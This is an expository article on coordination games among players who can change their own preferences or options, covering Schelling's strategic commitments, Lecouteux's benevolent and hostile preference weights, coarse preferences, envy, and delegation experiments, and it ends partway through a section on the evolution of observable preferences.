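# Coordination games among agents that can modify themselves

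## What is a coordination game, and what does it mean for a player to change itself?

In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices is stable, meaning that no player would gain by deviating if everyone expected that combination. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use are in such a game, because either side works if everyone picks the same one. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, normally assumes that players' preferences and available actions are fixed. Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists drop that assumption and study players that can change their preferences, options or way of deciding before the game starts. A negotiator does this when she asks her employer for instructions that leave no room to bargain, and a program does it when it rewrites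 its own code. These researchers ask which changes benefit a player, whether to make them early or wait, and whether the ability to make them helps players coordinate or leaves them in incompatible positions.

David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on coordination problems, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes that account as arguably still the standard view in philosophy. Greetings are an example of convention. People shake hands in some places and bow in others. Each custom works where everyone shares it, and each group could have ended up with a different one.

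### Best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. An action is a best response if it gives the player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An action is dominant if it is the best response whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict the others' actions.

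A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about it. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief would undermine itself. This argument is powerful when a game has one equilibrium, but when there are several, players cannot use it to work out which one to expect.

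Players can also randomise. In a mixed equilibrium they choose by chance, with particular probabilities, and a player is willing to do that only if the actions it mixes have the same expected payoff. To find the probabilities, one asks how often the opponent must take each action to leave the player indifferent. (A slightly odd consequence is that a player's own probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs.)

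### Four games

In each table one player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column. Row's payoff comes first.

Common-interest game:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players want to meet at A, so their interests don't conflict. Yet both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose B gets 1 by choosing B and 0 by choosing A. If the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p from choosing A and 1 − p from choosing B. These are equal at p = 1/3, so there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. In that equilibrium they miss each other with probability 4/9, and each expects 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would each get if both chose B.

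Stag hunt:

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The difficulty here is trust, because a hunter who goes for the stag gets 4 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3 regardless. If the partner joins in with probability p, the stag is worth 4p on average, so in the mixed equilibrium each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4 and expects a payoff of 3.

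Both hunting the stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Both hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is the best response to an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter is more than 75% confident that the partner will hunt it too. In the common-interest game, the corresponding threshold for playing A is only one third, so A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

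Game theorists disagree about which criterion should decide the stag hunt. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both terms, looked for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. They gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995. The economist Thomas Schelling had already doubted this approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). As Myerson recounts his objection, any selection rule would be self-enforcing once players generally accepted it. On Schelling's view, anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so to play it. Myerson illustrates this with two islands whose inhabitants play a stag hunt every day. The inhabitants are equally rational and have the same preferences, but custom on one island leads everyone to expect the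 bad equilibrium. If a single islander there behaves as people do on the rich island, he makes himself poorer, going from 3 to 0 in the table above.

Battle of the sexes:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The battle of the sexes is named after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Both players want to match, but Row prefers A and Column prefers B. Each gets 2 for matching on its favourite, 1 for matching on the other option, and 0 for not matching. Neither pure equilibrium is better for both players, and the game is symmetric between them, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between A and B. They fail to match with probability 5/9, and each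 expects 2/3, less than the 1 it would get by matching on the other's favourite.

Chicken:

| | Column: yield | Column: insist |
|---|---|---|
| Row: yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row: insist | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers head for each other, and each can yield by swerving or insist by driving straight on. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one yields, that driver loses face and gets 1, while the other gets 3. If both insist, they crash and each gets 0. The game has two pure equilibria (ones without randomising), in which one player insists and the other yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either player could get 3 by insisting. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the opponent yields with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + p from yielding and 3p from insisting, and these are equal at p = 1/2. In this equilibrium each player expects 1.5, and they crash one time in four.

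Some writers call Chicken an *anti*-coordination game because the players want to do different things, but its difference from a coordination game is partly a matter of labels. Suppose there are two plans, "Row goes first" and "Column goes first". If both players act on the same plan, they reach an equilibrium, with payoffs of 3, 1 or 1, 3. If each acts on the plan that favours itself, they crash. So they have to coordinate on who gives way, much as in the battle of the sexes. Unlike in that game, though, if each acts on the plan that favours the *other*, they do fairly well, getting 2 each.

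Myerson treats property in the same way. Two people stand near an asset worth V, and each either claims it or defers. A lone claimant gets V, but if both claim, they fight and each loses c. Anyone who defers gets nothing. In one equilibrium the first person effectively owns the asset, and in another the second does. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims with probability V/(V + c) and has an expected payoff of zero, however valuable the asset is. If V = 99 and c = 1, for example, each claims 99% of the time.

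### Leaders and followers

So far the players have chosen without seeing each other's choice. Now suppose one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before responding. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) assumes that everyone observes the leader's commitment perfectly. With two players, the follower then only has to choose the action with the highest expected payoff given that commitment. If the leader in Chicken commits to insisting, the follower gets 1 by yielding or 0 by insisting, so it yields and the leader gets 3. Row is a leader only if Column knows about the commitment before choosing. If Row insists at noon and Column chooses at one o'clock without knowing this, they are still playing the simultaneous game.

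### What a player can change

A self-modification is a change a player makes to its own preferences, available actions or decision rule, before or during a game. The simplest kind is removing an option, as an invading army does when it burns its boats so that it can't retreat. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "hard" commitment device and contrasts it with a "soft" one, which leaves every action available but changes the incentives, for instance through a penalty.

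A player can also change what it wants without acquiring a new desire. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) studies players who stop distinguishing between some outcomes. They sort outcomes into categories such as "unacceptable" and "fair" and treat everything within a category as equal. Someone who says she needs a certain minimum from a deal to pay back her mortgage is coarsening her preferences in this way.

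Changing the decision rule goes further, since the rule can make an action depend on what the other player does. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. The distinction matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant for both players although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a player that binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates gives the other a reason to cooperate, whereas an unconditional promise does not. Schelling even allows that a rational player might do well to destroy its own rationality if someone is about to make a threat that works only on rational people.

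Finally, a player can hand the choice to an agent, an insurance company, a machine, or a successor that it builds. Schelling gives an example in which Column moves first and Row second. The third number in each cell is a bystander's payoff.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Row: down | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

Row would play up if Column picked left and down if Column picked right. Column foresees this, so it picks right and gets 5, while Row gets 1. If Row instead irrevocably hands its move to the bystander, for whom up is dominant, Column expects 3 from left and only 2 from right. Column therefore picks left, and Row gets 5. Even if the bystander's 2 were deducted from Row's payoff, Row would keep 3.

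### Keeping score when preferences change

If preferences can change, a theorist risks declaring any change a success. Myerson warns that a theorist who lets preferences vary could "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it, and he gives this as a reason why economists prefer to hold preferences fixed. Separating a player's material payoff from its adopted preferences avoids this problem. The material payoff is what the player ends up with, measured by the goals it had before any self-modification, and it determines whether the change was worth making. The adopted preferences are the ones the player acts on afterwards.

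Take Chicken, and suppose Row comes to dislike yielding so much that it subtracts 2 from the value of any outcome in which it yields. Row now acts on these numbers:

| Row's adopted preferences | Column: yield | Column: insist |
|---|---|---|
| Row: yield | 0 | −1 |
| Row: insist | 3 | 0 |

Insisting is now dominant for Row, as it would be with any dislike greater than 1. If Column sees this, it can yield for 1 or crash for 0, the same choice it would face if Row had moved first and committed to insisting. Column yields, and Row's material payoff is 3. Removing Row's option to yield would have produced the same result. In this sense, a preference that makes one action dominant works like a commitment to that action, and economists who model the choice of preferences rely heavily on this equivalence.

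Changing its preferences commits Row less firmly than removing an action. An offer worth more than 1 to Row would still persuade it to yield to an insistent Column, but no offer could make Row yield if it had removed that action. If Column insists anyway, Row insists too, and they crash. Row then gets a material payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by yielding, although insisting was the better choice by its adopted preferences.

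### Schelling's strategic move

The idea that a player can gain by binding itself goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In Schelling's example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is his limit, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would rather walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

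Four years later Schelling called this kind of manoeuvre a strategic move, in which a player influences another's choice in its own favour by changing what the other expects it to do. The player does this by making some of its own outcomes worse and none better, a paradox Schelling thought most characteristic of games that mix conflict with common interest. In these games a player wants the other side to know its plans, provided that it has truly bound itself, whereas in a game of pure conflict it wants to hide them.

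The commitment has to bind, and many contracts bind less than they seem to. In Schelling's example, the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, though bets with many people would be harder to undo. The other side must also be able to see the commitment, since otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing (whether changes of preference can work unseen is a harder question). Finally, the other side must understand the commitment. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by a lone gunman with six bullets; their threat to overpower him is no use if he doesn't understand their language.

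News of a commitment also has to reach the other player in time. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding once signed. The buyer swears to pay no more than his price and posts the letter. Before it arrives, the seller may have sworn to accept no less than a higher price. Both are then bound by their oaths, and no sale can take place.

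## Which new preferences does it pay a player to adopt?

The buyer in Schelling's example used a bet to hold himself to $16,000. If he had come to hate paying more than that, and the seller had known it, he would have got the same price without a third party. Economists study this kind of choice as a game with two stages. In the first stage, each player adopts preferences. In the second, the players know each other's adopted preferences and act on them in the underlying game, reaching a Nash equilibrium. The adopted preferences are themselves in equilibrium if no player could have raised its material payoff by adopting different ones.

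The first stage needn't be a conscious decision. An owner who writes a manager's bonus contract chooses the preferences that will guide the firm, and in evolutionary models the more successful temperaments spread. Most of these models assume that players can't drop their adopted preferences when they act, and that the other side knows those preferences.

### Putting a weight on the other player's payoff

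Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, studies a simple family of preferences in which each player maximises its own material payoff plus a weight, w, times the other player's. A player is benevolent if w is positive, hostile if w is negative and neutral if w is zero.

A player can increase its material payoff by adopting a nonzero weight, even though that weight sometimes makes it pass up material payoff on purpose. Lecouteux opens with a case in which hostility raises a firm's profit. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose, for example, that the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two neutral firms each produce 1/3 and earn about 0.111. If one firm adopts a weight of −1, it wants to maximise the gap between its profit and its rival's, and it produces 1/2 whatever the rival does. The rival's best response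 is to cut back to 1/4. The hostile firm then earns 0.125, the same as it would have earned as a leader that fixed its output first, while the rival's profit falls to 0.0625.

The general rule comes from comparing two conditions. Call the players' actions x₁ and x₂ and their material payoffs Π₁ and Π₂. In the second stage, player 1 raises x₁ until a small further increase would no longer help it by its adopted preferences:

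∂Π₁/∂x₁ + w · ∂Π₂/∂x₁ = 0

(The symbol ∂Π₂/∂x₁ stands for the rate at which player 2's payoff changes as x₁ increases while x₂ stays put.) A leader that cared only about its material payoff would stop somewhere else, because it would allow for the follower's response. If player 2 changes x₂ by r for each extra unit of x₁, the leader's material payoff peaks where

∂Π₁/∂x₁ + r · ∂Π₁/∂x₂ = 0

The best weight for player 1 is the one that makes these conditions agree:

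w = r · (∂Π₁/∂x₂) / (∂Π₂/∂x₁)

In a symmetric equilibrium the fraction equals 1, so the best weight is simply r, the slope of the other player's response.

Actions are strategic complements if one player doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. So r is positive with complements and negative with substitutes. The fraction is positive if the players' actions affect each other in the same direction, for instance if each helps the other by contributing more. Complements therefore favour benevolent weights, and substitutes favour hostile ones. A benevolent player does more for the other than a neutral player would, and with complements the other responds by doing more too. With substitutes, a player gains by doing less, because the other makes up part of the difference.

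Lecouteux shows that at least one player gains by leaving neutrality except in special cases, such as when moving first would give neither player an advantage. However, the slope r depends on the preferences the other player has adopted, so a game with complements could in principle turn into one with substitutes if both players became hostile enough, and their hostility would then sustain itself. Lecouteux thinks players are unlikely to reach that state.

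### A public good, with complements and with substitutes

Suppose two players contribute efforts x₁ and x₂ to something that benefits both. With total effort y = x₁ + x₂, each player's material payoff in Lecouteux's example is

ay + (b/2)y² − (c/2)x²

where x is the player's own effort. Take a = c = 1. Each extra unit of total effort is then worth 1 + by to each player. If b is positive, contributions become more valuable as they accumulate, so they are complements. If b is negative they become less valuable, and they are substitutes.

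A player with weight w counts the shared benefit 1 + w times, so it sets its effort at (1 + w)(1 + by). Solving this for both players gives

x₁ = (1 + w₁) / (1 − b(2 + w₁ + w₂))

and likewise for player 2. The slope of a player's response to the other's effort is (1 + w)b / (1 − (1 + w)b). Setting this equal to w, as the rule requires, gives the equilibrium weight:

w = (1 − 2b − √(1 − 4b)) / 2b

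With b = 0.2, the equilibrium weight is about 0.38. Each player's effort rises from 1.67 under neutral preferences to 3.09, and its material payoff rises from 3.06 to 5.23. The next table shows the material payoffs if each player can choose only between staying neutral and adopting the equilibrium weight.

| b = 0.2 | Column: w = 0 | Column: w = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Row: w = 0 | 3.06, 3.06 | 4.79, 3.14 |
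| Row: w = 0.38 | 3.14, 4.79 | 5.23, 5.23 |

A player gains here by becoming benevolent, whatever the other player does. If Row alone becomes benevolent, it gains only 0.08, while Column, which stays neutral, gains about 1.7. The players still stop well short of full benevolence, which is a weight of 1. If both chose that weight, each would get 10, but the slope of the other's response would be only 0.67, so each would benefit from lowering its weight a little.

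With b = −0.2, the equilibrium weight is about −0.15. Effort falls from 0.71 to 0.64, and each player's payoff falls from about 0.97 to 0.91.

| b = −0.2 | Column: w = 0 | Column: w = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Row: w = 0 | 0.969, 0.969 | 0.904, 0.976 |
| Row: w = −0.15 | 0.976, 0.904 | 0.908, 0.908 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in preferences. If Column is neutral, Row gains by becoming hostile, because it saves effort and Column replaces a sixth of what Row withholds. If Column is hostile, Row does slightly worse by staying neutral, because it then does more than its share of the work. So both become hostile and end up worse off, although each would have got 1.11 if both had adopted a weight of 1. Lecouteux compares a player's decision to withhold effort to blackmail. In this example, withholding effort gains a player only about 0.006 (before rounding) and lowers the other player's payoff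 by almost eleven times as much.

If the structure of a game determines which preferences benefit a player, the game's designer can influence which ones players adopt. Lecouteux applies this to climate agreements between two identical countries. Each gains from its own output, and both suffer from the total pollution. Their outputs are substitutes, so each country has a reason to adopt hostile preferences and overproduce. A tax on every unit of pollution, paid to an international fund, doesn't change how one country's output affects the other's incentives. The countries therefore stay hostile after signing, and a tax calculated for neutral countries is too low.

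As an alternative, Lecouteux considers a trade sanction, under which the country with the laxer regulation pays a penalty per unit that grows with the gap between the two. A steep enough penalty turns outputs into complements, since a country that cuts back exposes the other to a larger penalty. At the rate that would be right for neutral countries, it remains right for any weight the two countries share. An extra unit of output by one country then harms the other through pollution and helps it equally by narrowing the gap, so caring about the other's payoff makes no difference to what either country does. (Two identical countries and a tax that nobody can evade are a long way from real climate talks.)

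### When the second stage has several equilibria

All of this assumes that the second stage has exactly one equilibrium, whatever preferences the players adopt. Lecouteux admits that this assumption is very strong but expects his main results to hold without it. Coordination games violate the assumption, so whether a player gains by changing preferences depends on which equilibrium the players reach afterwards.

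Take the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together is worth 4 each, a hare is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose a hunter puts weight w on the partner's payoff and thinks the partner will hunt the stag with probability p. By its adopted preferences, the hunter expects

- p(4 + 4w) + (1 − p)3w from hunting the stag;
- 3p + (1 − p)(3 + 3w) from hunting hare.

The first is larger when p is above 3/(4 + 4w). A neutral hunter needs to be 75% confident that the partner will hunt the stag, as before, but the threshold drops to 50% with w = 1/2 and to 37.5% with w = 1. If both hunters adopt a weight above 1/2, hunting the stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Hostility raises the threshold, which reaches 100% at w = −1/4. Below that, hunting hare is dominant, so fairly mild hostility eliminates the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag.

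Benevolence can't eliminate the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. A partner who hunts hare gets 3 regardless, so concern for that partner gives no reason to go after the stag alone. Two hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare will both do so, however much they care about each other. A single benevolent hunter also achieves much less than two. For asymmetric games, Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance multiplies together what the two players would each lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If the partner cares only about its own payoff, a hunter would have to care more than twice as much about the partner's payoff as about its own to make the stag equilibrium risk-dominant. Even then, risk dominance is only a guide to what players will expect, so a benevolent hunter can still end up going after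 the stag alone.

In Chicken, a driver can make the other yield by becoming hostile. If Row adopts a weight below −1/3 on Column's payoff, insisting is dominant for Row, because yielding to an insistent Column would give it 1 + 3w, which is less than the 0 it gets from a crash. A neutral Column then yields, just as it does when Row dislikes yielding. This agrees with the rule about substitutes, since more insistence by one driver makes the other want to insist less. The choice of preferences is also a game of Chicken, because if both drivers adopt such a weight, they crash, and once one has adopted it, the other does best to stay neutral and take 1.

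The rule fits the battle of the sexes less well. Hostility can pay there even though the players want to match, which seems to favour benevolence. If Row adopts a weight below −1/2, it would rather miss Column than meet at Column's favourite, so choosing its own favourite becomes dominant. Column goes along, and Row gets 2 because hostility has selected the equilibrium it prefers. The rule describes small adjustments around a single equilibrium, so it can't predict which of two equilibria the players will reach.

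### Greek debt and the difference from a bluff

Lecouteux reads the 2015 negotiations over Greek debt as an attempt to win a game of Chicken by changing preferences. Athens chose whether to adopt austerity measures, and Brussels chose whether to give aid. In this simplified version, either step alone would have prevented a default, and each side wanted the other to act.

| Material payoffs | Brussels: aid | Brussels: no aid |
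|---|---|---|
| Athens: austerity | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Athens: no austerity | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Greek government had promised its voters no further austerity. Athens could have claimed that it would keep the promise even at the price of default, but Brussels would have had no reason to believe it, because austerity is Athens's best response to a refusal of aid. In a newspaper article that February, the finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, himself a game theorist, denied that his government was bluffing. He wrote that the point of the talks was to "forge new motives", and he appealed to Kant's idea of doing what is right regardless of the consequences. Lecouteux represents the motives he described like this:

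| Athens's adopted preferences | Brussels: aid | Brussels: no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Athens: austerity | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Athens: no austerity | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Refusing austerity is now a dominant strategy for Athens. If Brussels believes this, it gives aid, and Athens gets its best material outcome. A bluffer has the preferences in the first table but claims to have those in the second. For a player who really has the second set, refusing is no longer a sacrifice, so the threat is credible.

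Greece eventually adopted an austerity plan, after Varoufakis had resigned. Lecouteux suggests that Varoufakis was probably committed but lost his majority within the government. If so, the case illustrates how hard it is for a group to adopt a preference, since colleagues can replace the person who holds it. Brussels was probably making a similar commitment. Several eurozone members, including Germany, insisted that they would give aid only in return for austerity. The model predicts that Greece would have defaulted if both sides had fully adopted their stated preferences.

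### Old equilibria survive

An earlier paper, *Choosing one's preferences* (Lecouteux, 2013), lets players adopt any preferences. It finds that they make strategic commitments whenever some leader-and-follower outcome is not already a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This condition holds in the duopoly above but not in most coordination games. In the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and Chicken, a leader brings about an outcome that was already an equilibrium, so a player can gain from new preferences only by reaching a better one of the existing equilibria.

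The same paper finds that some choice of preferences always leaves a Nash outcome of the original game in place. That outcome may be a bad one, so the freedom to choose preferences makes a better outcome reachable but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose both stag hunters like hunting hare so much that it is dominant for them. Neither can gain by changing its preferences, because its partner will hunt hare anyway, and both stay at 3. If one hunter were neutral, the other could escape by acquiring an equally strong taste for hunting stag, because the neutral hunter would then prefer 4 to 3 and hunt stag too.

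### Preferences that reward cooperation only when it is mutual

Concern for the other player is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* uses this one:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Row: defect | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 10, whatever the other does. The actions are therefore neither complements nor substitutes, so r is zero and the rule gives a weight of zero. A weight above 0.1 would make cooperation dominant for the player who adopts it, but the other player would then do best to stay neutral and defect, which gives the neutral player 11 and the benevolent player 0.

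A more selective change works better. Suppose each player would feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, which lowers the value of doing so by 3. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 8, less than the 10 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector causes no guilt, so it is still the best response. The players have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, also called an assurance game because each player cooperates if it is sure enough that the other will. With these payoffs, a player does better by cooperating if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above one third.

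A player can gain by adopting these preferences. If it adopts them alone, it loses nothing, because it knows that its neutral opponent will defect, and it defects too. If both players have them, they can cooperate and get 10 each. If one player then dropped its guilt, the other would defect in response, and the first player's payoff would fall from 10 to 1. All this depends on the players seeing each other's preferences and settling on mutual cooperation in the stag hunt they have created, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

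*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* gets mutual cooperation from an even smaller change, in which each player treats all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good. A player who expects the other to cooperate is then indifferent between getting 10 and 11, so cooperating is a best response. Neither player can raise its material payoff by going back to finer distinctions, because if it began to defect, the other's payoff would fall below 10 and the other would defect too.

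This cooperation seems more fragile than the kind based on guilt. A coarse player is indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and exploiting it, but strictly prefers to defect against a defector, so any doubt that the other player will cooperate makes it prefer to defect. The paper sustains cooperation by assuming that players start from the expected outcome and change their behaviour only if they strictly gain.

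Coarsening is also a more modest self-modification than adopting a weight, because it can make a player indifferent between outcomes but never makes it prefer a materially worse one. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore survives, whatever categories the players use, so coarse preferences cannot get two hunters who are stuck hunting hare to switch to stag. Coarsening doesn't settle the battle of the sexes either. Under the paper's stricter test, an outcome passes only if neither player could adopt new categories and be better off in *any* equilibrium that could follow. Such an outcome has to be at least as good for both players as every original equilibrium, and the battle of the sexes has no outcome like that.

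In some games, players choose a quantity such as effort or price, and a higher choice by one player always helps the other or always harms it. Once both players in such a game have stopped maximising their material payoffs against each other's actions, each treats the other better than a materially selfish player would. This holds even with substitutes, where Lecouteux's players become hostile. The difference arises because a coarse player has no reason to move while its result stays in the same category, but moves towards what is materially best for itself if the other player's behaviour pushes it out of that category. A player that currently enjoys generous treatment would lose it by provoking such a move, so it refrains.

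When only one player coarsens, the familiar pattern holds again. With substitutes, that player treats the other worse than a selfish player would. Which preferences benefit a player therefore depends on which ones the player can adopt, as well as on the game.

### Envy and getting ahead

*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) seems to contradict the rule about complements. It studies symmetric games in which some players maximise their material payoff and others are envious, meaning they also care about how their payoff compares with the average. In a two-player game with strict complements, the envious player earns more than the payoff-maximiser in every equilibrium where the two act differently.

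The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that the payoff-maximiser plays a, the envious player plays b, and the payoff-maximiser earns more. Since a is a best response to b, and the game is symmetric with strict complements, a is a better response to a than b is. The envious player could therefore switch to a, which would raise its own payoff and make the two payoffs equal. It would prefer both changes, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

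There is no contradiction, because they compare the players with each other, whereas Lecouteux compares a player's payoff with what it could have had under different preferences. In the public good game with b = 0.2, if Row adopts a weight of −0.2 and Column stays neutral, Row gets 2.82 and Column gets 2.38. Row gets more than Column, but both would have had 3.06 if Row had stayed neutral. Envy therefore helps a player that has to beat the other, even though it lowers the player's own material payoff. Beating the other player matters in evolutionary models, where a type spreads if it does better than the others in its population.

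In games with strategic substitutes, the two standards can give the same answer. Koçkesen and colleagues identify a class of these games in which envious players again do better. They also show that, in equilibrium, owners who choose their managers' objectives can reward them for profit relative to rivals.

### What people choose in experiments

Experimenters can't easily let people choose their own preferences. The closest alternative is delegation, where one person sets the incentives of another, who then plays the game. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested this with 180 participants in Tilburg. Half the sessions used a game with strategic complements and half used one with strategic substitutes. Each principal chose a number λ between 0 and 2, and her agent earned λ times her payoff plus (1 − λ) times the rival principal's. A λ of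 1 makes the agent neutral towards the rival, a lower λ makes him benevolent, and a higher λ makes him hostile. All four players saw both values of λ before the agents acted. Each λ applied for three rounds so that the agent could get used to it, and a session had 24 rounds, including three for practice.

| | Predicted λ | Average λ chosen | Share of choices above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.186 | about 60% |
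| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.382 | 73.6% |

With substitutes, the average choice matched the prediction almost exactly, although the most common choice was 2, the most hostile available. With complements, principals were predicted to make their agents benevolent, but on average they made them slightly hostile. Choices did not move towards the prediction as the sessions went on. The stakes weren't negligible, since each principal earns 67.2 points in the predicted equilibrium with complements, compared with 44.4 if both agents are neutral and play their equilibrium.

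Potters and Yang attribute the failure to the agents' behaviour. In the game with complements, where a higher choice helps the other side, agents chose an average of 7.33, when their incentives implied 6.57. Because agents were already cooperating more than their incentives called for, principals had less to gain by encouraging cooperation. The agents' behaviour also made λ a weaker tool than the theory assumes, and a slightly hostile setting was profitable. Principals were significantly less hostile with complements than in the other game, as the theory predicts, but only its prediction of hostility held in absolute terms.

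Even that half has mixed support elsewhere. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, owners in a duopoly where firms choose quantities could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which makes a manager more aggressive. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice made sense because the managers didn't play as predicted when their contracts differed. Du, Heywood and Ye (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, found that owners did choose the predicted weights on sales, but only under certain conditions, including that a robot played the manager. A player benefits from adopting new preferences only if the other players respond to them as the model predicts, which human managers often fail to do.

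Lecouteux also cites two bargaining experiments as evidence that people gradually learn to make the best commitment, though neither lets anyone change preferences. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), two players each demanded a share of 100 points and got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. Player B could first commit to not seeing player A's demand, which prevents A from asking for nearly everything and counting on B to accept the rest. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40% of B players chose ignorance at the start, but over 85% did towards the end of 15 periods. When A couldn't see it, and ignorance was therefore useless, only 18% chose it on average. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) varied the chance that the second player would learn the first player's demand, and first players asked for less when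 that chance was lower. Both results suggest that people can come to understand the strategic value of information, but concluding that they would learn to choose the right preferences is a bigger step.

Some evidence also comes from real firms. Potters and Yang describe a 2006 study in which Kedia found that executives' pay was tied more closely to sales, and less to profits, in industries where firms' actions are substitutes. This fits the theory, though pay may shape competition as well as respond to it. They also cite 2018 work by Bloomfield, who found that in industries where firms compete by choosing quantities, pay based on revenue became more common as the industry grew more concentrated, but only after a new rule forced firms to disclose how they paid their executives.

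## Does a change of preferences work if others cannot see it?

The role of disclosure in Bloomfield's findings on executive pay fits the following argument. A player's adopted preferences influence the other side only by changing what it expects the player to do. If the other side can't see the change, its expectations stay the same, and so does its action. With that action fixed, the player does best by maximising its material payoff, which a neutral player already does. A hidden change therefore can't raise the player's material payoff, and it lowers that payoff if it leads to a worse choice.

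In Chicken, suppose Row secretly comes to dislike yielding so much that it always insists. If Column was going to yield, Row gets 3, as it would have without the change. If Column was going to insist, they crash, and Row gets 0 instead of 1. Now suppose Column would normally insist, but notices Row's change with probability p and yields if it notices. Row's expected payoff is then 3p, so Row gains from the change if p is above one third.

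Players who can change their preferences secretly are also tempted to undo changes that help them both. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, guilt about exploiting a cooperator let two players cooperate and get 10 each. If one of them secretly loses its guilt and defects, it gets 11 if the other hasn't noticed and 1 if the other has. If the chance of detection is p, it gets 11 − 10p on average, so losing the guilt pays off when p is below 10%. Players who sort outcomes into broad categories face the same temptation. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* extends its results to players who are likely, but not certain, to notice a change in each other's categories. If they almost never notice, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain.

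If others believe a bluff, it is better than a real change. Either one makes Column yield in Chicken, but if Column unexpectedly insists, the bluffer can still yield. Since every player would like others to believe that it has changed, saying so is weak evidence. Row needs evidence that a bluffer couldn't easily copy, such as a published contract or a record of refusals that left it worse off.

### Preferences that spread because they pay

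Economists often study how the visibility of preferences matters using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, trace to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. In its models, people from a large population meet in pairs and play a game. They choose according to their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread, by inheritance or imitation. Preferences are stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences can't earn more than the residents.

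The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether others can see a player's preferences. A proposer offers a responder a share of, say, 10 coins. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about coins accepts a single coin, while one who resents unfairness might refuse anything below 4. If proposers can see this resentment, they offer 4, and resentful responders earn more than those who care only about coins. If proposers can't see it and resentment is rare, they offer everyone 1 coin, so resentful responders refuse and earn nothing.

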